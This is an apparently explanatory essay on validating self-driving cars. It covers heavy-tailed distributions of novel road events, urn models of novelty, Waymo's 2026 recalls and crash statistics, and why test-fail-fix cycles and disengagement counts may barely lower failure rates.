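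An autonomous system can also meet things that did not exist when it was tested. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of electric scooters. Developers did not foresee them, many data sets lack them, and a perception system without a scooter class would generally label the rider a pedestrian. The paper treats such change over time separately from rare events in a fixed distribution. It also counts the seasons as a source of change. Seasons can fit a fixed distribution if the log covers whole years, but a test that runs only from May to September misses part of that distribution.

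*Dynamics on expanding spaces* (Loreto, Servedio and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes between things that are new to one person and innovations that are new to everyone. The Pittsburgh Left, a local custom of letting a left-turning driver go before oncoming traffic when the light turns green, is new only to a visiting fleet, and a developer could learn about it from local drivers before the first trip. Scooters were new to everyone when they first appeared, so nobody could have supplied data on scooter traffic in advance.

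People may also change their behaviour in response to the system. Abrecht and colleagues describe a patch on a stop sign that makes a neural network miss the sign. People had little reason to make such a patch before cars used neural networks to read signs. Pedestrians who learn that a robotaxi always yields might start stepping out in front of it. Such reactions change the distribution of events. A small test fleet may not provoke them, because they depend on how many of these cars people meet and how familiar the cars have become.

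A changing world can keep the rate of surprises from falling to zero. Suppose existing kinds of event follow the 1/j² model, and newly invented kinds add one surprise every 2,000 encounters, or 0.05 percent. The total rate of surprises is about 0.12 percent after a million encounters and about 0.057 percent after 100 million, and no amount of further driving will bring it below 0.05 percent. Under a fixed distribution, the rate would keep falling towards zero.

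A rate of novelty that levels off is therefore evidence of change only over a long record. With α = 0.9, doubling the data lowers the rate by 7 percent, which is easy to mistake for a constant rate.

### Heaps' law and correlated novelties

Linguists found the same pattern in texts. A reader keeps meeting new words, but less and less often. By Heaps' law, the number of different words in a text of N words grows roughly as N^γ, where γ is less than 1 and plays the same role as α. Tria, Loreto and Servedio (2018), in *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's laws are determined by the expansion*, found a γ of about 0.45 in the Gutenberg collection of books. Loreto and colleagues report 0.78 for the tags that users gave web bookmarks on del.icio.us. With these values, a hundred times as much text would contain about 8 times as many different words, while a hundred times as many tags would include about 36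 times as many different tags.

The frequencies of rare words fit the model of kinds well. In the Gutenberg books, their frequency falls as rank to the power of about −2.25, which implies an α of 1/2.25, or 0.44. However, Tria and colleagues stress in the 2018 paper that this link between frequency and growth follows only if the words are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, an assumption they call strong and sometimes unrealistic.

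The variation between texts is a reason to doubt that words behave like independent random draws from a power law. With such draws, the standard deviation of the number of different words grows as the square root of the average, whereas in real texts it grows almost in proportion to the average. In the 1/j² model, the standard deviation is about 8 kinds after 10,000 encounters and 24 after a million, but the latter would be 76 if it grew in proportion to the average. If traffic resembles text in this respect, two fleets with equally long logs could differ in the number of new kinds of event they record by much more than the i.i.d. model predicts.

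*The dynamics of correlated novelties* (Tria, Loreto and colleagues, 2013) proposes a model in which one novelty makes others possible. It starts with an urn of balls that all have different colours. At each step, someone draws a ball at random, records its colour and puts it back with ρ more balls of the same colour. If that colour has never been drawn before, they also add ν + 1 balls of colours not yet in the urn. Repeated draws make familiar colours more common, while each first draw of a colour adds new ones that can be drawn later.

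When ν is smaller than ρ, the number of colours drawn in N steps grows as N^(ν/ρ). With ν = 1 and ρ = 2, it grows as √N, just as in the 1/j² model. When ν is larger than ρ, the number grows in proportion to N, so the rate of novelty never falls to zero. Adding new possibilities doesn't always produce a heavy tail. Loreto and colleagues discuss an older urn model, Hoppe's, which also keeps gaining colours, but their number grows only logarithmically.

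We can't tell from the growth curve alone whether novelties trigger one another or were on a fixed list from the start. In one variant of the urn, we can't tell even from the order of the draws. In this variant, a colour's first draw adds ν + 1 fewer copies than later draws do, so every draw adds ρ balls in total. The pattern of new and repeated colours then has exactly the same statistics as i.i.d. draws from a distribution that is chosen at random once and then fixed, with a tail index of ν/ρ. Such distributions belong to the Poisson–Dirichlet family, and Tria and colleagues link their urn to this family in the 2018 paper.

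Evidence of triggering has to come from the relations between events. In the 2013 paper, Tria and colleagues examined song listening, Wikipedia edits, tags and texts, and grouped related items, such as songs by the same writer. Items from the same group were closer together in the real sequences than in randomly shuffled copies. The plain urn doesn't favour related items, so they added groups of colours and made each draw more likely to come from the same group as the last. This version reproduced the clustering.

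The data are only consistent with triggering, because they show the events but not the possibilities that each event opened up. Similar cases occur on roads. The arrival of scooters led to people riding on pavements, two people sharing one scooter, and abandoned scooters lying across cycle lanes. But events on roads can also cluster for a simpler reason, such as a storm that causes floods, fallen branches and failed traffic lights on the same night.

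The urn's mechanism also fits listeners better than cars. A listener who discovers a song may look for more by the same artist, but encountering its first flooded road doesn't make a car more likely to encounter others. The closest parallel is when a developer handles one set of conditions well and then extends the ODD to new ones, which exposes the fleet to events it could not have met before.

### What survives a change of classification

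The analyst's definition of a kind affects both how many kinds there are and how fast new ones appear. *The dynamics of higher-order novelties* (2023) applies Heaps' law to pairs and triplets of items in music records, texts and scientific concepts. The law holds for these combinations too, but two sequences with similar rates of new single items can have different rates of new combinations. A fleet with almost no new objects left to discover in two cities might therefore still meet many more new combinations of objects in one city than in the other.

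In the example with 20 features, the missing mass for the same log of 10,000 encounters depends heavily on what the analyst counts as a kind. Counting single features gives 20 kinds and a missing mass of practically zero, while counting full combinations gives about a million kinds and a missing mass of 15 percent.

Abrecht and colleagues point out that the right level of detail depends on the purpose. Software planning a route through an intersection needs the lanes, signs and other road users, but not their colours and textures. Testing perception also requires lighting and appearance. At the level of pixels, the possibilities are practically infinite. If every distinct camera image counted as its own kind of event, almost every encounter would be new and the missing mass would stay close to 100 percent.

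The tail index can stay the same after a modest change of classification. Suppose an analyst splits every kind in the 1/j² model into equally common day and night versions. After 10,000 encounters, the fleet has seen about 195 kinds instead of 138, and the missing mass is 0.98 percent instead of 0.69. After a million encounters, both figures are also about 1.4 times what they would be without the split. A hundredfold increase in data still cuts the missing mass tenfold, so α is still 0.5.

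Grouping all the rare kinds of event together can hide the tail. If the analyst keeps the 20 most common kinds and puts everything else under "other", only 21 kinds remain, and the fleet will almost certainly meet them all within 10,000 encounters. The missing mass is then practically zero, but "other" still contains 3 percent of all encounters and an endless variety of events.

Dividing encounters into finer kinds can never lower the missing mass, because any encounter that is new under the broader classification is also new under the finer one.

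The total failure rate doesn't depend on how events are classified, so neither does the mileage bound. Suppose a car encounters water on the road 1,000 times. It handles 999 puddles correctly and fails once, on a flooded fast road. If "water on the road" is a single kind of event, its failure fraction is one in 1,000. Splitting it into puddles and flooded fast roads gives failure fractions of zero and one, but the total is still one failure.

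The choice of kinds affects what we can infer from the log about the next encounter. Past success with a kind reliably predicts future success only if the system handles all situations of that kind in much the same way, so a safety classification should, for example, separate puddles from floods. Even then, the car may handle many new kinds correctly, so the missing mass is not a failure rate.

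## Do road data show a heavy tail?

The mileage bound holds whether or not the kinds of events in driving follow a heavy-tailed distribution, but any forecast of how quickly surprises will become rare depends on the tail. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman (2018) wrote "Heavy Tail Distribution" with a question mark on a slide that contrasted common things that turn up in testing with edge cases that don't. The slide included no measurements.

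A test for a heavy tail would need a log of notable encounters in the order they happened, sorted into kinds by a rule the analyst fixed in advance. The fleet would also have to keep driving in the same places, because a new city brings new kinds under any distribution. The simplest test is the share of kinds that appear only once. As the log grows, this share approaches the tail index α under a power law, but falls towards zero for a finite list of kinds or a geometric distribution.

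### Curves that look like power laws

Even a good log may not settle the matter, because other distributions can imitate a power law over the range that the log covers. The simplest is a power law that stops. Take the 1/j² example from the previous section and end the list at the thousandth kind:

| | After 10,000 encounters | After a million encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Endless list | 138 kinds seen, 0.69% missing | 1,380 kinds seen, 0.069% missing |
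| List of 1,000 kinds | 132 kinds seen, 0.63% missing | 829 kinds seen, 0.019% missing |

After 10,000 encounters, the counts differ by six kinds, less than the standard deviation of about eight, so nobody could reliably tell the lists apart. But an analyst who fitted the endless list to this log would overestimate the number of surprises after a million encounters by a factor of nearly four.

A lognormal distribution is even harder to rule out. Here the logarithm of a kind's probability follows a bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The density of kinds with probability x is proportional to

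(1/x) × e^(−(ln x − μ)²/(2σ²)),

whereas a power law gives x^(−1−α). On a graph with logarithmic axes, the power law is a straight line with slope −1 − α. The lognormal has slope −1 − (ln x − μ)/σ², so it looks like a power law whose tail index, (ln x − μ)/σ², drifts downwards as the kinds get rarer.

The drift can be very slow. If σ is 5, the index falls by ln(100)/25, or 0.18, over a hundredfold range of probabilities, for example from 0.59 at the common end to 0.41 at the rare end. A straight line through that part of the curve would have an R² (the share of the variation the line accounts for) above 0.999. But at probabilities another 10,000 times smaller, the index would be only 0.04, and surprises would be disappearing almost as fast as with a light tail. A high R² is therefore poor evidence for a power law, and even weaker evidence about events rarer than any in the log.

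### A power law in acceleration

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, fitted a power law to real driving data, though not to kinds of event. The data on human drivers came from German motorways, American intersections and a Chinese freeway. The data on automated cars came from Waymo's public data, the Argoverse 2 data set and several trials of adaptive cruise control, which controls a car's distance from the one in front.

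From 2.4 seconds of past movement, a neural network predicted the mean and standard deviation of the car's acceleration 0.2 seconds later. Chen and colleagues subtracted the predicted mean from the actual acceleration and divided by the predicted standard deviation. A large result, s, means that the car did something the network did not expect, such as braking very hard. They then fitted the curve

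P(|s| > x) = (1 + x/a)^(1/k),

where a sets the scale and k is negative. For large x this is a power law, and the tail gets heavier as k moves away from zero.

The 27 fits have an average R² of about 0.97, and the worst has 0.74. Many traffic simulators use the bell curve, but departures of more than five standard deviations were, on average, about 71,000 times as common as it predicts. The same ratio for the shifted power law averaged 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match.

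This is good evidence against the bell curve but much weaker evidence for a power law. Chen and colleagues also tried the Laplace distribution and Student's t, which misestimated the frequency of extreme departures by roughly a factor of ten. However, Student's t also has a power-law tail, so its poor fit can't show that the tail is a power law. A lognormal or a power law with a cut-off would be harder to rule out.

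Some of the fitted values are also implausible. In four of the 27 fits, k is below −0.5, which gives the curve an infinite variance. Tyres limit how hard a car can brake or swerve, so the real distribution must be bounded. For MicroSimACC, one of the cruise control data sets, the fitted curve puts about 21 percent of departures beyond five predicted standard deviations. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 4 percent could lie that far out if the network had predicted the spread correctly. The network apparently predicted too little spread for these cars, which may explain some of the excess over the bell curve.

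Chen and colleagues then simulated traffic to see whether the power law produces realistic crash rates. Simulated human drivers with bell-curve variation had no crashes in 35.3 million miles. With power-law variation they had 3.1 crashes per million miles, which was not significantly different from the real rate of about 2 (z = 0.88). That z-score implies that the power-law simulation covered about 1.3 million miles and had only four crashes. Four crashes in that distance are compatible with any rate from 0.8 to 8 per million miles, so the result is weak evidence that the simulation matches real traffic.

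Even a perfect fit would describe how drivers behave, not the kinds of event they encounter. One familiar kind, such as a car ahead slowing down, could produce the whole distribution if drivers respond to it differently. The curve also doesn't measure severity, because the hardest braking in the data may have prevented a crash.

Counts of objects come closer to measuring kinds. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, write that common cases in safety-critical perception often outnumber rare ones by more than a million to one, while existing training methods for handling such imbalance usually manage less than a thousand to one. But their source for the million-to-one figure is the RAND mileage report, which counted crashes, injuries and deaths, not objects.

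In a data set with a fixed list of labels, the number of kinds can't grow with the data, because annotators have no label for an object that nobody thought of. Scenario counts have the same problem if engineers write the list of scenarios first. Such counts can show how unequal the familiar kinds are, for example that cars outnumber wheelchairs, but not how many unfamiliar kinds remain.

### The curse of rarity

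Liu and Feng doubt that the shape of the tail matters much. They object that people use the term "long-tail challenge" without defining it, and argue that the real difficulty is the "curse of rarity". Safety-critical events are rare and occur in a space with a vast number of variables, including the weather, the road layout and the behaviour of every road user. Most driving data therefore contain very little information about these events.

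The proof concerns how neural networks learn. An algorithm calculates a correction to the network's parameters for each training example, then adjusts the parameters using the average correction over a batch. Suppose a fraction ρ of examples are safety-critical and the corrections from all the others average to zero. Let Y be one component of the correction and m its mean.

- Using every example, the variance of the estimated correction is proportional to E[Y²] − m².
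- Setting the ordinary corrections to zero leaves the mean unchanged. If ordinary and critical corrections have the same average square, the variance is now proportional to ρE[Y²] − m², which is at most ρ times as large.

The ordinary examples therefore multiply the variance by at least 1/ρ. If one example in a million is critical, the random error in each adjustment is at least a thousand times larger than it would be with the ordinary examples set to zero. Liu and Feng acknowledge that their assumption about the squares holds best early in training, when the parameters are still close to random. The variance is inversely proportional to the probability ρ, but they call its growth exponential because they measure rarity in powers of ten.

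This creates an awkward feedback. A safer car has fewer critical events, so each improvement leaves less to learn from.

The large number of variables adds a separate difficulty. In an earlier version of their paper, Liu and Feng (2022) explain that approximating a function of d variables to within an error ε can take about (1/ε)^d evaluations if all we know about the function is a limit on how steeply it changes. For ten variables and an error of 0.1, that is 10 billion evaluations.

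The proof does not depend on how many kinds of critical example there are. If one example in a million is critical, the result is the same whether all the critical examples show a cyclist swerving or each shows something different. Liu and Feng are therefore right that the shape of the tail is not essential here, and it is not essential to the mileage bound either, but it is essential for knowing how much remains to be discovered. A fleet that has recorded 100 critical events may have little left to find if they were all of one kind, but almost certainly has a lot left if each was of a different kind. In the earlier version, Liu and Feng described the long-tail challenge as one of "seemingly endless" scenarios, which implies variety as well as rarity.

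### Waymo's recalls in 2026

Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles after a single event on 20 April, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). An empty car reached a flooded section of a 40 mph road, detected water that might be too deep to cross, and continued at reduced speed. The Los Angeles Times wrote that "some vehicles" had driven into floods, but the filing lists only this one.

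The car had detected the danger, so the failure was in its response. On the same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to restrict service at times and places where fast roads were likely to flood. This reduced the ODD again, and Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed the report in May.

The November recall over closed freeway lanes concerned a problem Waymo had already tried to fix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 cars and describes 13 earlier entries into freeway construction zones. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps, and on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo attributed the problem to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Every driverless car had the new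 software by 29 June, but the eleven incidents behind the November recall began on 1 October.

Whether those incidents were novel depends on how they are classified. Freeway construction zones were a familiar kind of event by then, but some of the details may have been new. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that one car tried to get around a police vehicle deliberately slowing traffic. A recall for a familiar kind of event is evidence that the repair was incomplete, and can be explained without a heavy tail.

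The other November recall, over manual traffic control, fits the idea of new combinations better. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a second-hand account of the filing, describes a collision on 8 May. Crossing traffic hid the officer who had stopped the car, and the car then moved forward and hit a vehicle emerging from behind a large obstruction. Waymo completed the software update on 6 November, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal (2026).

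### Waymo's crash record

Over the same period, Waymo's crash figures stayed far below its human benchmark. Waymo published a comparison at 170 million driverless miles and an update at 220 million (Waymo, 2026). El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) gives the newest figures. All three sets of figures include crashes regardless of fault.

| Data up to | Driverless miles | Crashes with serious or fatal injuries | Crashes with any injury |
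|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 170 million | 92% fewer | 82% fewer |
| March 2026 | 220 million | 94% fewer | 82% fewer |
| June 2026 | 271 million | 95% fewer | 82% fewer |

Each row includes the miles in the row above, so some of this stability is automatic. But assuming the benchmark didn't change, the injury figure could stay at 82 percent only if the reduction over the 101 million miles added in 2026 was itself about 80 to 84 percent.

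Waymo's newest injury crash rate is 0.67 per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, or about 182 crashes instead of 1,023 over 271 million miles. The figure for serious crashes depends on far fewer events. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports 55 fewer serious crashes than the human benchmark. At a 95 percent reduction, that is about three crashes where the benchmark predicts 58. Allowing for chance in a count of three, the true reduction could be anywhere from 85 to 99 percent. Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to report fatal crashes separately.

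Waymo made these comparisons itself, and some of its choices affect the result. Clubic reports that Waymo applies a 32 percent correction to the human injury figures because people don't report every crash to the police. Without the correction, the reduction would be about 75 percent. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* adds that the cities have almost no snow and that Waymo could not adjust for the time of day.

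Waymo compares crash rates on surface streets only. This is the most important omission for the recalls, because cars entering closed freeway lanes don't affect the figures.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, independently compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the IIHS found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, over about 50 million driverless miles, and 4.06 for human drivers. Crashes with injuries were 81 percent less frequent, according to Clubic, although Waymo's overall crash rate in Austin was 4 percent higher than the human rate. The study supports Waymo's figures for injuries, but its data end in 2024, before the events behind the 2026 recalls.

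Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, warning that current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion. It also reports Koopman's criticism that aggregate safety figures can serve as publicity and play down edge cases and minor incidents. His criticism is fair, since injury rates leave out incidents such as a car blocking a fire engine, but it doesn't make those rates wrong.

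### How surprises and a low crash rate fit together

New kinds of event add to the crash rate only when they lead to crashes. Suppose, for illustration, that Waymo's cars encounter new kinds of event 1,000 times per million miles and that one in 10,000 of these encounters ends in an injury. These encounters would then add 0.1 injury crashes per million miles, less than a sixth of the total of 0.67. At 50 million miles a quarter, the fleet would still have 50,000 such encounters, and about five would injure someone.

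A low rate of harm per surprise is believable because a car can often slow down or stop without identifying what is in front of it. Luck helps too. The flooded car was unoccupied, and none of the eleven freeway incidents in the autumn led to a collision.

A car can therefore have a low crash rate even if the tail is heavy, and frequent surprises alone don't show that it is dangerous. Surprises also become more noticeable as the fleet grows. Waymo had just over 1,500 cars in 2025, according to KTVU's *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 self-driving cars after minor crashes*, and about three times as many by late 2026. If each car has surprises at the same rate as before, the fleet now has about three times as many a week.

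It is tempting to treat the recalls as a list of kinds and calculate a tail index from them. By the end of 2025 there had been four, over a towed vehicle, a utility pole, gates and chains, and, as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) records, stopped school buses. Floods and construction zones made it six by mid-2026. Meanwhile, the mileage rose from 170 million to 271 million. If the number of kinds grows as n^α, then

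α = ln(6/4)/ln(271/170) = 0.87,

which looks like a very heavy tail. With one recall fewer in 2026 the answer would have been 0.48, and with one more it would have been 1.20, which is impossible for a tail index.

More recalls would reduce this sensitivity, but they would still be the wrong data. A recall records a failure that Waymo decided to report, whereas a tail index depends on every new kind of encounter, including those the car handled well. One recall may cover a single event, like the flood, or 16 collisions with gates, chains and other obstacles over three years. Two recalls may cover nearly the same kind of encounter, as the two over freeway closures did. Recall dates are also unreliable, because the collision at the officer's intersection happened before the June recall decision but led to a recall only in November. Waymo also added cities and freeways and changed its software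 over these years, so the recalls don't come from one fixed distribution.

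## Why can finding and fixing failures barely lower the failure rate?

When a test car fails, engineers look for the cause, change the software and resume driving. Each successful repair removes one way of failing. The mileage bound can't show whether enough driving and repairing will produce a safe car, because it applies only to a system that nobody changes. The repaired car's failure rate depends on how much of the original rate came from the kinds of failure that the test happened to reveal.

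*Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (Koopman, 2018) argues that a heavy tail of surprises could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by a simple process of driving, failing and fixing. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) list this approach, which they call "fly-fix-fly", among the bad habits of validation.

### Two systems with the same failure rate

In his 2018 talk, Koopman compared two imaginary systems that each drive a billion test miles and meet an unsafe surprise once per million miles on average. The first has 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles, and the second has 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles.

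Let λ(j) be the rate at which failures of kind j occur, and T the number of test miles. Kind j escapes the test with probability e^(−λ(j)T). Suppose that engineers repair each kind perfectly after its first failure and break nothing else. A kind then adds λ(j) to the later failure rate if it escaped the test, and nothing if it didn't. The expected failure rate after the test is therefore

R(T) = Σ λ(j) × e^(−λ(j)T), over all kinds j.

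This has the same form as the missing mass, but it adds up failure rates instead of the probabilities of encounters.

For the first system, λ(j)T is 10 and e^(−10) is about 0.000045, so the expected failure rate falls from one per million miles to one per 22 billion. In 99.5 percent of such tests, the engineers find all 100 kinds.

For the second system, λ(j)T is 0.01 and e^(−0.01) is 0.99. The engineers find and fix about 995 kinds of failure, nearly ten times as many as the first team, but these are only 1 percent of the list, and 99 percent of the failure rate remains. The average distance between surprises rises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

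Each team could tell which situation it was in by counting failures over the last 100 million miles of the test. The first team would almost certainly see none, while the second would see about 99, almost as many as in the first 100 million miles.

### A slope rather than a ceiling

Koopman calls this the "heavy tail testing ceiling". His second system is a simplification, because real kinds of failure would not all be equally rare. We can replace the equal rates with a power law in which λ(j) is proportional to j^(−1/α), and keep the total at one failure per million miles. If α is 0.5, a billion miles of testing and perfect repair results in about 43 repairs and leaves 2.2 percent of the original failure rate. If α is 0.9, the same testing results in about 623 repairs but leaves 56 percent. The number of repairs is again a misleading measure of how much the failure rate has fallen.

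The next table gives the average distance between failures after longer tests.

| Kinds of failure | 1 billion test miles | 10 billion | 100 billion | 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, equally rare | 22 billion miles | practically no failures left | practically no failures left | practically no failures left |
| 100,000, equally rare | 1.01 million | 1.11 million | 2.72 million | 22 billion |
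| Power law, α = 0.5 | 46 million | 145 million | 458 million | 1.4 billion |
| Power law, α = 0.9 | 1.78 million | 2.24 million | 2.82 million | 3.56 million |

None of these systems has a true ceiling, since more testing always lowers the failure rate as long as repairs are perfect and the environment stays the same. With the 100,000 equally rare kinds, the rate barely falls over the first 10 billion miles, then falls much further once the test is long enough for most of them to appear. The power laws produce no such drop. Their failure rate, like the missing mass, falls in proportion to T^(α−1), where α is the tail index, so halving it takes 2^(1/(1−α)) times as many miles. That is four times as many for α = 0.5 and 1,024 times as many for α = 0.9.

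The relevant index is the one for failures, which may differ from the one for encounters. If a car handles common situations well and rare ones badly, its failures will be spread more widely over rare kinds of situation than its encounters are. Nobody has published a reliable value of either index for driving, so these figures illustrate what a heavy tail would do and don't describe any real fleet.

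Koopman's recent view is also less absolute than the word "ceiling" suggests. In his essay on edge cases, he writes that the question was always whether developers could catch enough of them to make the remaining risk tolerable, not whether they could catch them all. He thinks this is at least a decade away, if it is possible at all.

### A bound for a known number of faults

Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield found a limit on the failure rate after repair that doesn't require knowing how common each fault is. A very common fault will almost certainly show itself during the test, and a very rare one contributes little even if it survives. The worst faults are in between. The contribution λe^(−λT) is largest when λ = 1/T, where it equals 1/(eT), with e ≈ 2.718. With N faults, the expected failure rate after perfect repair can therefore be no higher than

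N/(eT).

For Koopman's first system, the bound is 100/(2.718 billion), or one failure per 27 million miles. The true rate is far lower, at one per 22 billion miles, but the bound guarantees a 27-fold improvement without any knowledge of the individual rates.

For the second system, the bound is one failure per 27,000 miles. This is useless, because the car failed only once per million miles before any repairs. In general, the bound is uninformative when N, the number of faults, is more than e times the number of failures the unrepaired system would have during the test. The unrepaired car would have 1,000 failures in a billion miles, so the bound is informative only if there are fewer than about 2,700 faults. With 100,000 faults, the test would have to be longer than 37 billion miles.

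The bound is infinite when the list of faults is endless, but an assessor can partly avoid this by applying the bound to only the N most common faults and adding the combined rate of all the others. In the power law with α = 0.5, N = 41 gives a bound of 3.0 percent of the original failure rate, close to the true 2.2 percent. However, the assessor then needs a bound on the combined rate of the remaining faults, which a heavy tail makes hard to know.

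### Counting bugs and choosing tests

Software faults differ enormously in how often they cause failures. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, cite a study by E. Adams of faults in large IBM systems. More than 60 percent were "5,000-year bugs", meaning that each caused a failure once in 5,000 years of operation on average.

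Suppose a program has 60 such faults and one that causes a failure every five years. Together the 60 rare faults cause one failure every 83 years. Fixing all 60 would lower the failure rate by less than 6 percent, while fixing the common one would lower it by 94 percent.

Adams's finding gives the share of faults that are rare, not the share of failures they cause, so it is not evidence of a heavy tail, though it is sometimes taken as such. In this example, most faults are very rare and the tail hardly matters. In Koopman's second system, by contrast, the rare faults are so numerous that they make up the whole failure rate. The IBM figure does show that the number of bugs a team has fixed is a poor measure of how much safer its product has become.

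This matters when choosing between mile-based testing, where a car meets situations as often as it would in service, and scenario-based testing, where engineers choose the situations, usually difficult ones. The industry largely prefers scenario-based testing because it takes far less driving. Zhao and colleagues compare the two using an older model of software testing.

In the simple version of the model, a system has a single fault, which a randomly chosen scenario triggers with probability q. After t random scenarios, with perfect repair if the fault appears, the expected failure probability is

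q × (1 − q)^t,

which is the residual-rate formula for one fault. In scenario-based testing, engineers divide the ODD into n groups of scenarios and run t(i) tests in group i. If each test in that group finds the fault with probability d(i), the expected failure probability is

q × Π (1 − d(i))^t(i), multiplied over all groups i.

If each chosen test has the same probability of finding the fault, scenario-based testing does better whenever that probability is higher than q. Engineers may fail to meet this condition if they choose tests for the wrong kind of difficulty.

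In another case, the fault lies within one of n groups, and engineers divide their tests equally among the groups. Scenario-based testing then does better than random testing if that group makes up less than 1/n of real driving, and worse if it makes up more. Suppose there are 100 groups and 10,000 tests, and the fault affects 1 percent of scenarios involving closed lanes. If closed lanes make up 0.1 percent of driving, random testing has a 90 percent chance of missing the fault, and scenario-based testing has a 37 percent chance. If they make up 10 percent, random testing almost always finds the fault, but scenario-based testing still has a 37 percent chance of missing it. Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither method is better in general.

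The model assumes that the groups cover the whole ODD, which engineers can't guarantee when they list them in advance. Koopman and colleagues describe a related problem, the "pesticide paradox". If engineers keep running the same simulations and fixing bugs until every simulation passes, the system is free only of the bugs that those simulations can find.

Even well-chosen test scenarios may not lower the failure rate much if the tail is very heavy. If tests made every kind of failure a thousand times as frequent as on the road, a billion test miles would reveal as much as a trillion ordinary miles. This would cut the remaining failure rate more than thirtyfold with α = 0.5, but only by half with α = 0.9.

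### Growth models and disengagements

Engineers don't know how many faults remain, but they can see whether failures are becoming less frequent. A software reliability growth model uses the intervals between past failures to predict when the next will occur. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that each fault causes failures at random, that engineers try to fix it when it does, and that the growing intervals between failures show how fast the software is improving.

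The models assume different things about the faults, so choosing one means making an assumption about the tail. In the Goel–Okumoto model, the expected number of failures by mile *T* is *a* × (1 − e^(−*bT*)), as it would be if there were *a* faults, each causing failures at the same rate *b* until its repair. In Duane's model, the number grows in proportion to a power of *T*, as it does when the faults follow a power law. In the table above, the 100,000 equally rare kinds and the power law with α = 0.9 give nearly the same failure rate after 100 billion miles, but after a trillion the rates differ by a factor of about 6,000.

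Zhao and colleagues fitted eight models to Waymo's reports of disengagements in California, in which control switches from automated driving to the human safety driver. The reports covered 528 disengagements over 51 months but gave only monthly totals, so the team assigned each event a random time within its month. The models disagreed, and Goel–Okumoto was too optimistic. Faults with unequal rates could explain this, since the common ones disappear first and leave the rare ones behind, but disengagements have many other causes. After correcting the models for their past errors, the team estimated that the median distance to the next disengagement was 7,000 to 8,000 miles.

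Such forecasts are useful for planning a test programme, but they don't support a claim that the car is safe. Zhao and colleagues (2020) explain that disengagements measure the human driver's behaviour as well as the car's. A nervous driver may take over when nothing is wrong, or because the ride is uncomfortable. The driver and the car may both fail to detect a real danger that passes without consequences. As the software improves, drivers may also trust it more and pay less attention, so the count can fall partly because they miss more problems. A company that wants a good record also has an incentive to reduce disengagements instead of danger.

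A falling trend also doesn't mean that every update is an improvement. The latest version, which is the one carrying passengers, may be worse than the version before. A growth model can't show this until the next failure comes surprisingly early.

For serious failures, that warning may take a very long time to appear. A median of 7,500 miles corresponds to about 92 disengagements per million miles if they occur at a steady rate. Suppose an update raises the rate of fatal errors from one per 100 million miles to one per 10 million. Even if the safety driver catches every one, the expected number of disengagements in a million miles rises by only 0.09. Chance variation in that number is about 100 times as large, so a tenfold increase in fatal errors would not show in the count.

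### Can one repair remove many kinds?

The residual-rate formula assumes that each repair removes only one kind of failure, which may be too pessimistic for a system that learns from examples. Engineers who retrain it on one flooded road hope it will also recognise flooded roads that were not in its training data. If retraining generalises well, developers don't have to encounter every rare kind of failure before they can address it.

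We can put this into the formula. Suppose one repair removes a group of G kinds, all equally common. The group fails at rate Gλ until its first failure and then disappears, so its expected contribution after the test is

Gλ × e^(−GλT).

Without generalisation, G separate kinds would contribute the same amount to the failure rate after G × T miles of testing. Generalisation across G equally common kinds therefore has exactly the same effect as testing for G times as long.

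In Koopman's second system, the result can depend heavily on how many kinds of failure each repair removes. If each repair removes 10 kinds, 90 percent of the failure rate remains after a billion miles; if it removes 100, 37 percent remains. If it removes 1,000, the 100,000 kinds behave like 100, as in the first system.

Repairs help less under a power law with α = 0.9. Repairs that each remove 1,000 kinds of failure of similar rarity lower the remaining failure rate only from 56 to 28 percent. Retraining would achieve more if learning from common failures also prevented rare ones, because engineers would no longer have to wait for a rare kind to appear. For example, a car that learns to stop before any water of unknown depth might handle many kinds of flood after seeing only the most common kind.

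The argument against heavy tails therefore depends on how far real repairs generalise. Koopman doubts that they generalise reliably, and points out that retraining may not even fix the problem it targets. He speculates that end-to-end learning, in which one network learns the whole task from sensor data to driving decisions, may be to blame, because it can be hard to find out which training data would correct a given behaviour. Repairs to Waymo's cars provide some evidence, and the best documented of them concerns school buses.

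### The school bus repair

In most of the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating a Waymo car that had driven around a stopped bus in Atlanta. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought similar incidents had very likely happened before.

Waymo's recall report to NHTSA, filed that December, traces the problem to a software release dated 20 August, which changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. The cars already had features to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the update, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. Waymo installed a correction between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 citations for this behaviour and no collisions.

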